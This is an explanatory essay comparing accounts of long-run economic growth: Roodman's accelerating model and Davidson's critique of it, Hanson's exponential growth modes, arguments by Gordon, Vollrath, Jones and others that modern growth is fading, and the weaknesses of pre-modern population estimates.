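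The good overall fit is compatible with the failed test because a model can fit twelve thousand years of history overall and still be badly wrong about the next thirty years. When simulations start in 10,000 BC, actual output mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles, but the simulations vary enormously in timing. One simulated economy explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not done so by AD 5000.

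The model also has difficulty explaining the longer record. When Roodman used yearly recent data and started the model in 1 million BC, growth never took off in 97.8% of simulated histories. Perhaps humanity was very lucky, and only the descendants of a lucky species are around to study its history. Roodman also suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the model leaves out too much, including the effect of language on how ideas spread.

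The probability of 10^−69 deserves little weight for similar reasons. It accounts for random shocks within the model but not for the chance that the model is wrong, which is far greater than one in 10^69.

### Why growth theory allows an explosion

Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up. The missing factor may be delay, since the equation treats invention as a continuous flow that spreads across the world instantly, while real inventions take time to make and adopt. Delays would keep output finite but still allow it to become extremely large.

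Roodman nevertheless thinks that economists should take the tendency to accelerate seriously, because it follows from standard growth theory once technology depends on the economy. In Robert Solow's growth model, technology and the labour force grow at constant rates that the economist chooses in advance. Output per person then settles into steady growth. Roodman argues that Solow in effect built steady growth into the model, since nothing in it explains why technology should improve at a constant rate.

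Without that assumption, growth speeds up, as a simple example shows. An economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. Reinvesting some of that output adds one unit to each input. Every input doubles, and output quadruples because of increasing returns. In the next generation, reinvestment is four times as large, so each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. One generation later, each input reaches 42 units and output reaches 1,764, a 49-fold rise.

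If technology stayed at one unit, output would rise from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Growth accelerates because the economy invests in technology as well as in everything else.

Using broadly plausible settings, Roodman found that such an economy almost never grows at a steady positive rate, but instead explodes or decays. In two of his simulations, population started at 1. When the other inputs started at 0.03117, the economy stagnated for centuries and then exploded around 1800, but when they started at 0.03107, it never took off.

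Natural resources can turn explosive growth into collapse. Roodman added to his model a stock of resources that renews itself by 0.1% a year but that production uses up. The slow renewal made growth take off about a thousand years earlier. But rising output used up resources ever faster, and once they ran down, output fell to almost nothing.

This simulation has the same weakness as World3, because people in it keep using resources at the same rate per unit of output however scarce those resources become. Roodman hopes the result is unrealistic, but it shows that a model can reproduce past acceleration without predicting unlimited growth. He concludes more broadly that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output could rise or fall sharply.

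### Why the trend broke

The 1960 equation implied that population should have been growing by about 1.5% a year in 1960, but it was growing by 2%. The growth rate fell below the curve in the mid-1970s, though population itself took longer to fall behind. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still above the curve in 1994. By then, staying on the curve required growth of 3% a year, about twice the actual rate.

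The feedback broke down at its last step. For most of history, people used extra output to feed larger families. In the modern world, richer people have fewer children, so higher output no longer leads to faster population growth. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, even as the country became far richer.

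Kremer's fuller model shows how the feedback could end itself. Population takes time to adjust to new technology, so as technology improves ever faster, population falls behind and income per person rises above subsistence. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth eventually falls. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also presents a model that matches thousands of years of nearly constant living standards followed by a dramatic rise within two centuries.

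Even without more births, higher output can still pay for more research, because a richer country can train more of its people as scientists and engineers. But the share of people who do research can rise only to a point. Extra income also buys more machines, though so far these have done little to replace the people who come up with ideas. Some forecasters therefore think artificial intelligence able to do research could do what population growth once did and turn higher output into more ideas.

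Growth in frontier countries also counts against the simplest version of Kremer's model. World population is about six times what it was in 1870. If technology's growth rate were proportional to population, it should now be about six times as high, yet American output per person still grows by about 2% a year. A positive β in the technology equation avoids this problem, because steady growth then requires a growing number of researchers.

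### What the model can forecast

Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, re-examined the model while studying how fast the world economy might grow by 2100. At first he gave it more weight than standard forecasts of 3% growth or less, because its acceleration followed from theory and fitted thousands of years of data. The standard forecasts seemed simply to assume steady growth.

Davidson changed his mind because the technology equation can also explain both periods. Before the late nineteenth century, output determined how many people could live, so research effort and growth accelerated together. Since then, research effort has grown roughly exponentially, and so has output per person. He therefore relies on models of this kind by default. They imply that growth will gradually slow if population levels off.

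Davidson thinks Roodman's projection depends in practice on population rising whenever output does. The equations allow explosive growth with a constant population, but only with more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with the last hundred years.

Davidson also objects to the high starting growth rate in Roodman's model, which gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043. The model starts at about 7%, which is roughly halfway from 2% to 24% when measured in doublings of the growth rate, and the remaining doublings are the quickest. When Davidson adjusted the model to start at 3.5% in 2020, the median date for 30% growth moved to about 2075. When he started it at 2%, the rate typical of frontier countries, the date moved to 2110 or later.

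He does not claim that these adjustments improve the model, since the recent period could be unusually slow. The higher starting rate describes world growth, which includes catch-up in poorer countries. The lower one fits better if most of that catch-up will end before growth accelerates. Either way, predicting an explosion by the middle of the century depends on ignoring the economy's recent growth rate.

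Davidson concludes that the model is useful mainly for showing that growth could accelerate dramatically if output again increased the number of people, or other minds, who produce ideas. That could happen through a return to Malthusian conditions, human cloning or advanced AI. Even then, the historical data would be only a rough guide to how fast growth would accelerate, because AI systems and human families multiply in very different ways. The model also can't predict when a new technology might restore the link between output and the number of minds, because its dates assume that the link already exists.

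## The argument that growth changes in a few large jumps

Roodman and Kremer fit the long record with a single curve on which growth keeps speeding up. Robin Hanson thinks the economy has instead passed through a few growth modes, long periods that each had a roughly constant growth rate, with fairly quick changes between them. If he is right, it is normal for growth to stay steady for a century and then change suddenly.

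Hanson set out the argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which he first drafted in 1998. According to Roodman, he was the first to study output, and not just population, over such a long period.

### Two formulas

Hanson started from De Long's preferred series, which includes the fourfold bonus for new goods. For dates before 10,000 BC, he replaced De Long's population figures with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points, of which only two are older than 10,000 BC and about sixteen fall between 1900 and 2000.

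His simpler formula, a sum of exponentials, treats the economy as several parts, each with its own constant doubling time. For example, an economy of 1,000 units might double every 900 years and contain a new sector of one unit that doubles every 15 years. At first the new sector hardly affects total growth. After a century it makes up less than a tenth of the economy, but total growth is already nearly six times as fast as at the start. After about 150 years the new sector is nearly as large as everything else, and about fifty years later the whole economy grows at close to the new sector's rate.

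The best fit had four terms, with doubling times of about 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson identified the first, second and fourth as hunting, farming and industry. He thought the 58-year term was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

His other formula, which he preferred, can make a change abrupt or gradual. Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y into total output:

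C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is the plain sum. The growth rate of the total is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a is large, the weight shifts quickly to the new mode, which Hanson interprets as the new mode replacing the old one. If a is between 0 and 1, the weight shifts slowly, which he interprets as the two modes complementing each other. With this formula he needed only three terms:

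| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Began to dominate | Growth rate compared with previous mode | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BC | about 150 times (compared with animal brains) | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 | AD 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The last column compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. Hanson compared hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He acknowledged that brain size is not obviously a kind of output.

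The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farmers. With these values, growth took about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to the farming rate, which is about 1% of the time the economy took to double in the hunting era. The same stage of the industrial change takes about 430 years, nearly half the doubling time of the farming era, and ends around 2230.

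### What the industrial mode is

In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, an email about a draft of Hanson's paper, Hal Finney (2000) asked how industry could start to dominate only around 2020 if agriculture was already a small part of rich economies. Hanson answers in the paper that much of the economy outside farming must still belong to the old mode.

The formula's arithmetic also makes it hard to treat the modes as sectors. With a = 0.094, two equal parts of 100 units combine to make about 160,000, whereas a plain sum would be 200. Adding up the output of factories therefore wouldn't give the "industry" term.

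Hanson looked for activities that were already growing at the new rate before the whole economy was. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20. He tentatively suggested that the new growth mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists.

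### How well the formulas fit

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for the CES formula and 1.8% for the sum, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favors his formulas, because each has eight adjustable constants, while a simple hyperbolic curve has two or three.

These percentages also can't be the typical gap between the curve and the data, because De Long's figures for the farming era differ from a steady 909-year doubling by about 13% on average. Hanson's percentages are probably averages of squared errors in logarithms. If so, the typical gap is about 13% for the CES formula and 32% for the hyperbolic curve, still a clear difference. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* objects that Hanson, like most others who fit such curves, never systematically worked out how to measure quality of fit.

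Hanson tested whether his formulas could have predicted the twentieth century. Using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in De Long's series it grew 37-fold. The CES formula forecast only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data, but its estimate of when industry would dominate was 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates. The test is not fully independent, because he chose both formulas knowing what had happened after 1900.

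### Projecting the next jump

To extrapolate, Hanson assumes that the next jump will resemble earlier ones in how much it speeds up growth. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. If the next mode grows 144 times as fast as industry, as industry does compared with farming, its doubling time will be

329 / 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

A jump as large as the one from hunting to farming would make output double every 1.3 weeks, and one as large as the jump from brain growth to hunting would make it double every 2.1 weeks. If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, it would grow about seven million-fold in a year and reach Karnofsky's limit of 234 doublings in about ten years.

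To estimate the date of the next jump, Hanson assumes that growth modes last for similar numbers of doublings. By the fitted dates, farming dominated for 6,875 years, or 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. If industry dominates for 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each, it will last about 48 years from 2020, until about 2068 (Hanson gives 2067). The same calculation gives 2075 if industry lasts as many doublings as hunting did, and 2120 if it lasts as many as brain growth did.

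He also counted the doublings of output that each mode added, shown in the last column of the table. By that count, the next jump should have come in 1976 if industry resembled farming, or in 1996 if it resembled hunting. Both dates had passed before he published the paper. If industry resembled brain growth, the jump would come in 2072.

Hanson illustrated the change with a jump that first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value, after an effect of less than 0.4% the year before. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between 2 million BC and 2040. He thought computers that replace most human labour might start a growth mode this fast, and noted that computer hardware had already been doubling every one or two years for decades. Even a much slower mode, with a doubling time of two years, would double the economy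 twenty times in forty years, so he expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the jump.

### The industrial doubling time

Every projection from the CES formula depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, but the world economy has never grown nearly that fast. In De Long's preferred series, output doubled about every 15 years between 1950 and 2000. Without the adjustment for new goods, it doubled about every 18 years.

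Finney doubted that industry could sustain such a short doubling time. Hanson replied that in the middle of a transition, growth is only half as fast as at the end, so a 15-year doubling time was consistent with the model.

That was a fair answer in 2000, but it implies that growth should have sped up since then. On the fitted curve, output grows 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 and by about 5.9% in 2026. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019. Extending De Long's bonus for new goods at its earlier pace raises that increase to about 2.3-fold, and raises the IMF's growth forecast for 2026 from 3.1% to about 3.8%.

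The plain sum fits better, because its industrial term doubles every 15 years, which implies roughly 2.4-fold growth over those 19 years. But its forecast for the next mode is much vaguer. Its four past speed-ups, again counting the one from brain growth, give possible doubling times of about three weeks, five weeks, one year and four years. Comparing the length of the current mode with earlier ones puts the next mode at 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. The close agreement on a doubling time of one to three weeks therefore comes from the formula that has fitted worse since 2000.

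The CES formula also gives later dates if the industrial mode is slower. On the fitted curve, total output doubles about 4.2 times between 2020 and 2067. If each doubling took 20 years, that much growth would take until after 2100.

### Two or three past jumps

Hanson identifies only two jumps between modes of human output, or three if brain growth counts. The size of the jump to farming depends on the growth rate in the hunting era, which is estimated mainly from a few guesses about prehistoric population.

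The draft that Finney read shows how much these guesses matter. It used De Long's original prehistoric figures, and the CES formula needed four modes to fit them instead of three. The hunting mode had a doubling time of 130,000 years and followed a slower mode with a doubling time of 1.4 million years, so growth sped up only about tenfold between them. If the next jump were that small, the new doubling time would be about seven months instead of one to three weeks. The estimates for farming and industry hardly changed between the two versions.

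Hanson's stated confidence changed too. He wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) that the economy might change to a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (March 2000), he wrote that "we should expect" a jump within a century, to a doubling time measured in weeks. The abstract of the December 2000 version says the record "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The change from weeks to days may not reflect a new calculation, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days. The weaker wording in the December version suits a sample of two or three jumps much better.

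In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson again expected a jump within about a century, this time to an economy that doubles every month or faster. He also proposed testing the model against the past. If the model is right, the capacity of forager societies should have grown fairly smoothly, apart from temporary disasters. He admitted that the data for that era are poor.

### Why a jump could come soon without a date

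Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may make more attempts at finding one. In both cases, the timing of a new mode depends on how much the economy has grown, not how many years have passed. The hunting economy took nearly two million years to double about nine times, but an economy that doubles every 15 or 20 years would do so in 135 to 180 years. A jump within the next century is therefore plausible even if growth is now steady or slowing.

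The economy has doubled about 26 times since 2 million BC, including about ten so far in the industrial era, and its growth rate has jumped twice. If every doubling carried the same chance of a jump, the chance of one in the next five doublings, or about a century at the present pace, would be about 31%. But with only two jumps to go on, the 95% confidence range runs from about 4% to 74%, even if Hanson has divided history into the right modes.

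Smooth acceleration supports a predicted date better than a theory of jumps does, because the current growth rate and the scale effect B together determine how long it will take the curve to go to infinity. Anyone can check that forecast against later output, which has in fact fallen below Roodman's curve. Under a theory of jumps, growth could look the same ten years before a jump as two hundred years before one. This makes the theory hard to refute, and it means the slowdown since the 1970s is hardly evidence against another jump.

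The best warning of another jump would be a small part of the economy growing much faster than the rest. If a sector making up 0.1% of output doubled every year, it would match the rest of the economy in about ten years. But Hanson notes that fast-growing activities almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Someone counting scientific journals in 1750 could have noticed their unusual growth, but would have had little reason to expect the world economy to follow.

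## The argument that modern growth was a single rise that is now fading

On Hanson's theory, the slower growth of the last fifty years is little evidence of what comes next. Several economists who study the United States give the slowdown more weight. They argue that fast modern growth depended on changes that could happen only once, such as electrifying homes or sending most teenagers to secondary school, and that growth is fading as these changes run out.

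### American productivity since 1870

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, shows the slowdown better than output per person because it leaves out changes in how much people work. The table's first three rows cover the whole economy and come from *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) by the economist Robert Gordon. The other rows cover only businesses, where productivity usually grows somewhat faster. The 1973–1995 row is based on official data, and the last three come from *SF FedViews* (2026), a regular report by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

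| Period | Growth in US output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6 |
| 1973–1995, businesses | about 1.5 |
| 1996–2004, businesses | 3.3 |
| 2005–2022, businesses | 1.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026, businesses | 2.5 |

Newer figures confirm that US productivity growth has recovered. Outside farming, it averaged 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is close to the 2.1% average since 1947 reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The 3.6% in The Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and quarterly figures are volatile. However, no recent period has matched the two decades after the mid-1940s, according to The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* (2026).

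TFP, which also accounts for the amount of capital, has recovered less. It grew by 0.6% a year between 2007 and 2019 and 1.0% a year between 2019 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which also adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, shows a fall of 0.4% in the year to mid-2026. Much of the recent gain in output per hour therefore came from firms investing more and using their workers and machines more intensively.

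Other rich countries have done worse. In 2024, falling TFP held back growth in 14 of the 21 countries for which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had data.

The slowdown is harder to see in output per person, which in Gordon's figures grew by 1.8%, 2.4% and 1.8% a year in the first three periods of the table. Between 1920 and 1970, shorter working hours offset part of the gain in productivity. After 1970, hours per person rose slightly as more women took paid jobs, which hid part of the slowdown.

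### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon attributes the fast growth of 1920–1970 to a group of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and running water. Building them into homes, factories and cities took decades, and some of the gains, such as bringing running water into a home, could happen only once. Travel speeds rose from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and ordinary airliners have not become faster since. Computers later brought a second period of fast growth, but Gordon thinks it was shorter because they changed a narrower part of life, mainly communication, information and entertainment.

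He forecast that output per hour would grow by only 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. With an ageing population working fewer hours per person, output per person would grow by 0.8% a year. After allowing for rising inequality and higher taxes, he expected the disposable income of the typical American to grow by 0.3% a year.

So far, the productivity forecast has been too low. By the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in businesses was 20% above its 2017 average. Growth at Gordon's rate would have raised it 11%. His forecast was for the whole economy, but businesses produce about 77% of output. Even if productivity had not risen in the rest of the economy, the overall rate would have been about 1.6% a year, still above his forecast. Counting from 2015 makes the gap smaller but does not eliminate it.

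Gordon has also publicly bet the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson that productivity outside farming will grow by no more than 1.8% a year during the 2020s. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year for nearly seven years, so Gordon will win only if it averages less than about 1% from late 2026 to the end of 2029.

The forecast still has fourteen years to run, and a few good years don't refute the argument behind it. But that argument shows only that particular gains cannot recur. Gordon relies mostly on the record since 1970 for his claim that future inventions will bring smaller gains, and that record might look very different after one more invention as widely useful as electricity.

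### Slower growth as a result of success

In *Fully Grown* (2020), Dietrich Vollrath explains most of the slowdown without assuming that invention has failed. Output per person in the United States grew by about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century and by about 1% a year from 2000 to 2016. Vollrath attributes about 0.8 percentage points of that 1.25-point drop to slower growth in human capital, meaning the amount of work people do and the skills they bring to it.

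Smaller families explain much of the slowdown in growth. When people start having fewer children, the share of the population that works rises at first because there are fewer children. Decades later, the large older generations retire and the share falls. Schooling also rose more slowly once most young people were finishing secondary school. Vollrath counts smaller families as a success because they came from higher incomes, better contraception and more freedom for women.

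Another 0.2 points came from the shift to services. Factories became so productive that people could buy all the goods they wanted with a smaller share of their income, and they spent more on services like health care and education, where productivity rises slowly. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If goods fall from half of spending to a quarter, overall growth drops from 2% to 1.5%, although neither sector has slowed.

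Vollrath's account fits the recent revival better than Gordon's does, because an ageing population mainly reduces hours worked, and output per hour can still grow quickly. His account also gives less reason for pessimism about the distant future. In the example, growth could never fall below 1%, however far the shift to services went, and the share of people who work stops falling once the age structure settles. To argue that growth will approach zero, we need a reason to think that technology will stop improving at its past pace.

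### Schooling and research cannot rise forever

John Fernald and Charles Jones gave such a reason in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014). They divided American growth into its sources with an equation that can be written, leaving out constants, as

output per person = (capital/output)^(α/(1−α)) × skills × (research share × population)^(λ/β)

Here α is capital's share of income. The last term stands for technology, which in the long run depends on the number of researchers. That number is the share of people who do research multiplied by the population of all the countries producing new technology, not just the United States.

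Between 1950 and 2007, growth averaged 2.0% a year. Fernald and Jones attributed 0.4 points of this to more schooling, 1.2 points to the rising share of people in research, and the remaining 0.4 points to population growth. Capital grew only as fast as output, so it added nothing. About four-fifths of growth therefore came from increases in schooling and the research share, which cannot continue indefinitely.

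A rough calculation shows how soon these sources of growth would run out. If an extra year of schooling makes a worker about 7% more productive, adding 0.4 points to growth requires the average worker to have one more year of schooling every 17 or 18 years. After two centuries, people would be spending about 11 more years in school. With the earlier value of 0.375 for λ/β, the share of workers in research would have to grow by 3.2% a year to add 1.2 points. If that share started at 1%, every worker would be a researcher in less than 150 years.

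This explains how growth could stay near 2% for so long and still be temporary. If steady American growth came from a succession of one-off increases, it is weaker evidence about the future. But the accounting can't be used to predict when growth will slow. Fernald and Jones noted that China and India could supply many more researchers for decades, and that machines might eventually do some of the research. The division of growth among its sources also depends on the model, because nobody can directly observe how much of the growth in technology came from research. In a later version, Jones put the contribution of population growth at only 0.3 percentage points.

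### Where growth settles

In the technology equation, growth is steady only when research keeps up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the growth rate of technology that remains after the temporary sources are gone is therefore

g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and n = 1%, technology grows by a third of a percent a year and takes about 210 years to double. With n = 0, the long-run growth rate is zero.

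Growth would take a long time to reach these rates. In the table, technology starts out growing by 1.33% a year, the rate that 4% annual growth in research would sustain with the same λ and β. Research growth then changes suddenly to the figure in the first column.

| Growth in researchers (% a year) | Technology growth after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
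| 1 | 0.80% | 0.61% | 0.46% | 0.33% |
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.27% | 0% |
| −1 | 0.55% | 0.31% | 0.14% | 0% |

Growth approaches zero in both of the last two rows, but technology levels off in only one of them. With a constant number of researchers, technology keeps improving, though it takes about 175 years to double and eight times as long to double again. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only what today's number of researchers would do in 100 years, so technology levels off at about 1.7 times its present level.

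Jones explored this second case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his model, if population keeps shrinking at a constant rate, living standards stop rising while the number of people falls towards zero, which he calls the Empty Planet. In the alternative, the Expanding Cosmos, population and living standards both keep growing. In a version of the model where people choose how many children to have, a society that waits too long to encourage larger families can end up on the Empty Planet path even if it then adopts the best available policy.

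The result is relevant because world population will probably peak this century. But it requires population to keep shrinking for centuries, and n is the number of researchers, not the total population. That number could keep growing long after population peaks if poorer countries train more scientists.

### Growth by constant amounts

A simpler statistical argument for fading growth doesn't require counting researchers. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) ask whether TFP rises each year by a constant percentage or by a constant amount. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They find that if American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. The growth rate falls because the same increase is a smaller fraction of a larger total. The last three rows below extrapolate this pattern.

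| Year | TFP (1947 = 1) | Growth rate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 2067 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 2147 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| 2947 | 26.0 | 0.1 |

Output per hour grows faster than TFP, because better technology makes it worthwhile to give each worker more capital. If capital receives a third of income, output per hour grows one and a half times as fast as TFP, or about 1.3% a year in 2026. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) noted that the yearly gains in living standards would keep getting larger in absolute terms even as the growth rate approached zero.

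To test the two patterns, Jones and colleagues fitted both to American data and compared their forecasts ten years ahead. Starting with 90% confidence in constant percentage growth, they ended almost certain of constant amounts, though the evidence became clear only after about 1970. Measured by average squared error, the constant-amount forecasts were off by less than half as much. They also did better in 22 of 23 countries. (The text names Ireland as the exception, but the table of errors shows Greece.)

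That near-certainty applies only to comparing two patterns, and the paper acknowledges that it can't rule out growth that curves upward slightly. A later version by Jones and colleagues makes the narrower claim that American growth is "conditionally additive". Recent growth has also been faster than the table implies. The official TFP figure of 1.0% a year for 2019–25 looks close to the table's implied rate, but the paper's data measure labour only by hours, so they count gains from better-trained workers as TFP. The official figure excludes those gains, which would add about 0.3 points.

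The yearly amount has also changed over time. It rose by a factor of about 3.5 between the 1920s and 1950, and Philippon finds earlier increases in the late 1600s and early 1800s. Neither pattern could have been used to predict the rise that began around 1930. A similar rise now would lift TFP growth from 0.8% to nearly 3% a year. Over several centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like exponential or even accelerating growth. The finding supports a continued slowdown only while the present linear trend lasts.

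On the other hand, growth could fade faster than the table suggests. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year while the yearly gain in TFP has stayed the same. If all that extra research was needed to keep the gains constant, they will shrink once research effort stops growing.

### Mismeasurement, delay and recovery

Some economists doubt that the slowdown is real, because official output figures omit much of the value of free maps, search engines and video calls. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group, says Trammell's examples show that technological progress could speed up enormously with little change in measured growth. But statisticians have always missed part of the value of new goods, so this omission can explain a slowdown only if they now miss more than they used to.

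Chad Syverson tested whether uncounted digital goods could explain the slowdown in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). He estimated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity had not slowed after 2004, far more than most estimates of the internet's unmeasured value. If uncounted digital goods were the cause, countries that used more information technology should have slowed down more, but they had not. Gordon adds that the official figures also missed much of the benefit of electric light and clean water, so correcting them for every period might make the slowdown look worse.

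A better reply is that major inventions can take decades to raise productivity. According to a timeline from the San Francisco Fed (2026), scientists established the principles of electric power between the 1820s and 1840s, and commercial electric lighting arrived in 1879, but electricity transformed factories only in the 1920s. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same system of shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners rearrange the whole factory. Weak productivity growth in the decades after an invention could therefore mean either that the technology is disappointing or that its large gains are still to come.

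*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which growth continues even though every technology eventually runs out of improvements. Established firms improve their existing technologies until they run out of ideas and close, and new firms replace them with technologies that still have room to improve. This answers the claim that growth must end because each great invention is eventually used up. But the model assumes that new firms keep finding such technologies, which Gordon doubts.

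Productivity growth has also recovered before. It roughly doubled in the mid-1990s after more than twenty slow years. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the United States has entered another fast period. With data up to the end of 2025, the estimate is 57% based on output per hour but only 21% based on total factor productivity. The model's signals were similarly mixed when it was given data only up to 1997, even though a fast period had already begun.

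But the recovery of the 1990s lasted only about nine years, and growth then fell back to the rate of the slow decades before it. Another surge of that length would make Gordon's forecast for 2040 badly wrong. It would be much weaker evidence against Charles Jones's formula, which describes the rate at which growth will settle after schooling and the research share stop rising.

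## What estimates of pre-modern growth can and cannot show

Economists have good data on the American slowdown, but nobody measured output before about 1700, and few states counted their people. Arguments for three accounts of long-run growth depend on that earlier period. In the first, growth accelerated smoothly. In the second, it rose in a few large jumps. In the third, it was slow and irregular for thousands of years and then rose once, around the Industrial Revolution. The slowdown since the 1970s looks like an interruption if growth has been speeding up for ten thousand years, but there is less historical reason to expect another rise if growth rose only once.

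### Where the old figures come from

Most long-run series draw on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases. Kremer took most of his figures for the period after 10,000 BC from the *Atlas*, and De Long took his population figures from Kremer. Maddison also used the *Atlas* extensively for the period before 1500.

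The Yale economist Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. Their figures for Burma go back to 400 BC, but their evidence was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. Where they knew little about a country, they often borrowed from a similar one. They gave Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and 35% of countries the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. They also rounded so heavily that the *Atlas*'s figure of 39% for Portugal's population growth in the fifteenth century could have come from unrounded growth of anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

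McEvedy and Jones thought that population had grown at a roughly constant rate until the late Middle Ages. They preferred their total for AD 1 partly because it fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve". Anyone who uses the *Atlas* to test whether population grew exponentially before 1500 is therefore partly testing what McEvedy and Jones already believed. They also aimed for world totals that agreed with earlier ones, so that agreement is not an independent check.

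The output series add another form of circular reasoning. Guinnane says that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. De Long then inferred average incomes in the ancient world, which nobody recorded, from population growth, assuming that population grew faster when people were better off. If an estimate of population in 1500 is too high, a series made this way overstates earlier growth twice, in both population and incomes.

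The same problem affects Ashraf and Galor's finding that productive land supported denser populations but not richer ones. This finding is part of the evidence for Kremer's feedback between population and ideas. Ashraf and Galor took their population figures from the *Atlas* and divided its regional totals among modern countries by assuming equal density within each region. If McEvedy and Jones used the fertility of land to estimate how many people lived there, some of the correlation between productivity and density would appear whatever the true populations were.

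### A 1.5-fold error in AD 1

In a reply to a review of this evidence, Christiano pointed out that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 could remove the apparent acceleration after that date. The table shows why by keeping Kremer's populations for 10,000 BC (4 million), 1500 (425 million) and 1700 (610 million) and changing only the figure for AD 1.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth from 10,000 BC to AD 1 (% a year) | Growth from AD 1 to 1500 (% a year) | Growth from AD 1 to 1700 (% a year) |
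|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (1.5 times lower) | 0.033 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| 255 million (1.5 times higher) | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.051 |

Growth was about 60% faster in the fifteen centuries after AD 1 than in the ten thousand years before if Kremer's figure is right, but it slowed if the higher figure is. The two periods' growth rates would be equal if about 231 million people were alive in AD 1, only 36% more than Kremer assumed. An error in the AD 1 figure affects the later period's growth rate much more because that period is shorter.

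If the comparison runs to 1700, growth speeds up in every row. But maize and potatoes spread from the Americas during the two extra centuries, and someone who believes in a single modern transition could say that the transition had already begun by 1700.

### Garfinkel's review

As far as the researcher Ben Garfinkel could tell in his 2020 review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Those figures cover most of the period in which farming spread.

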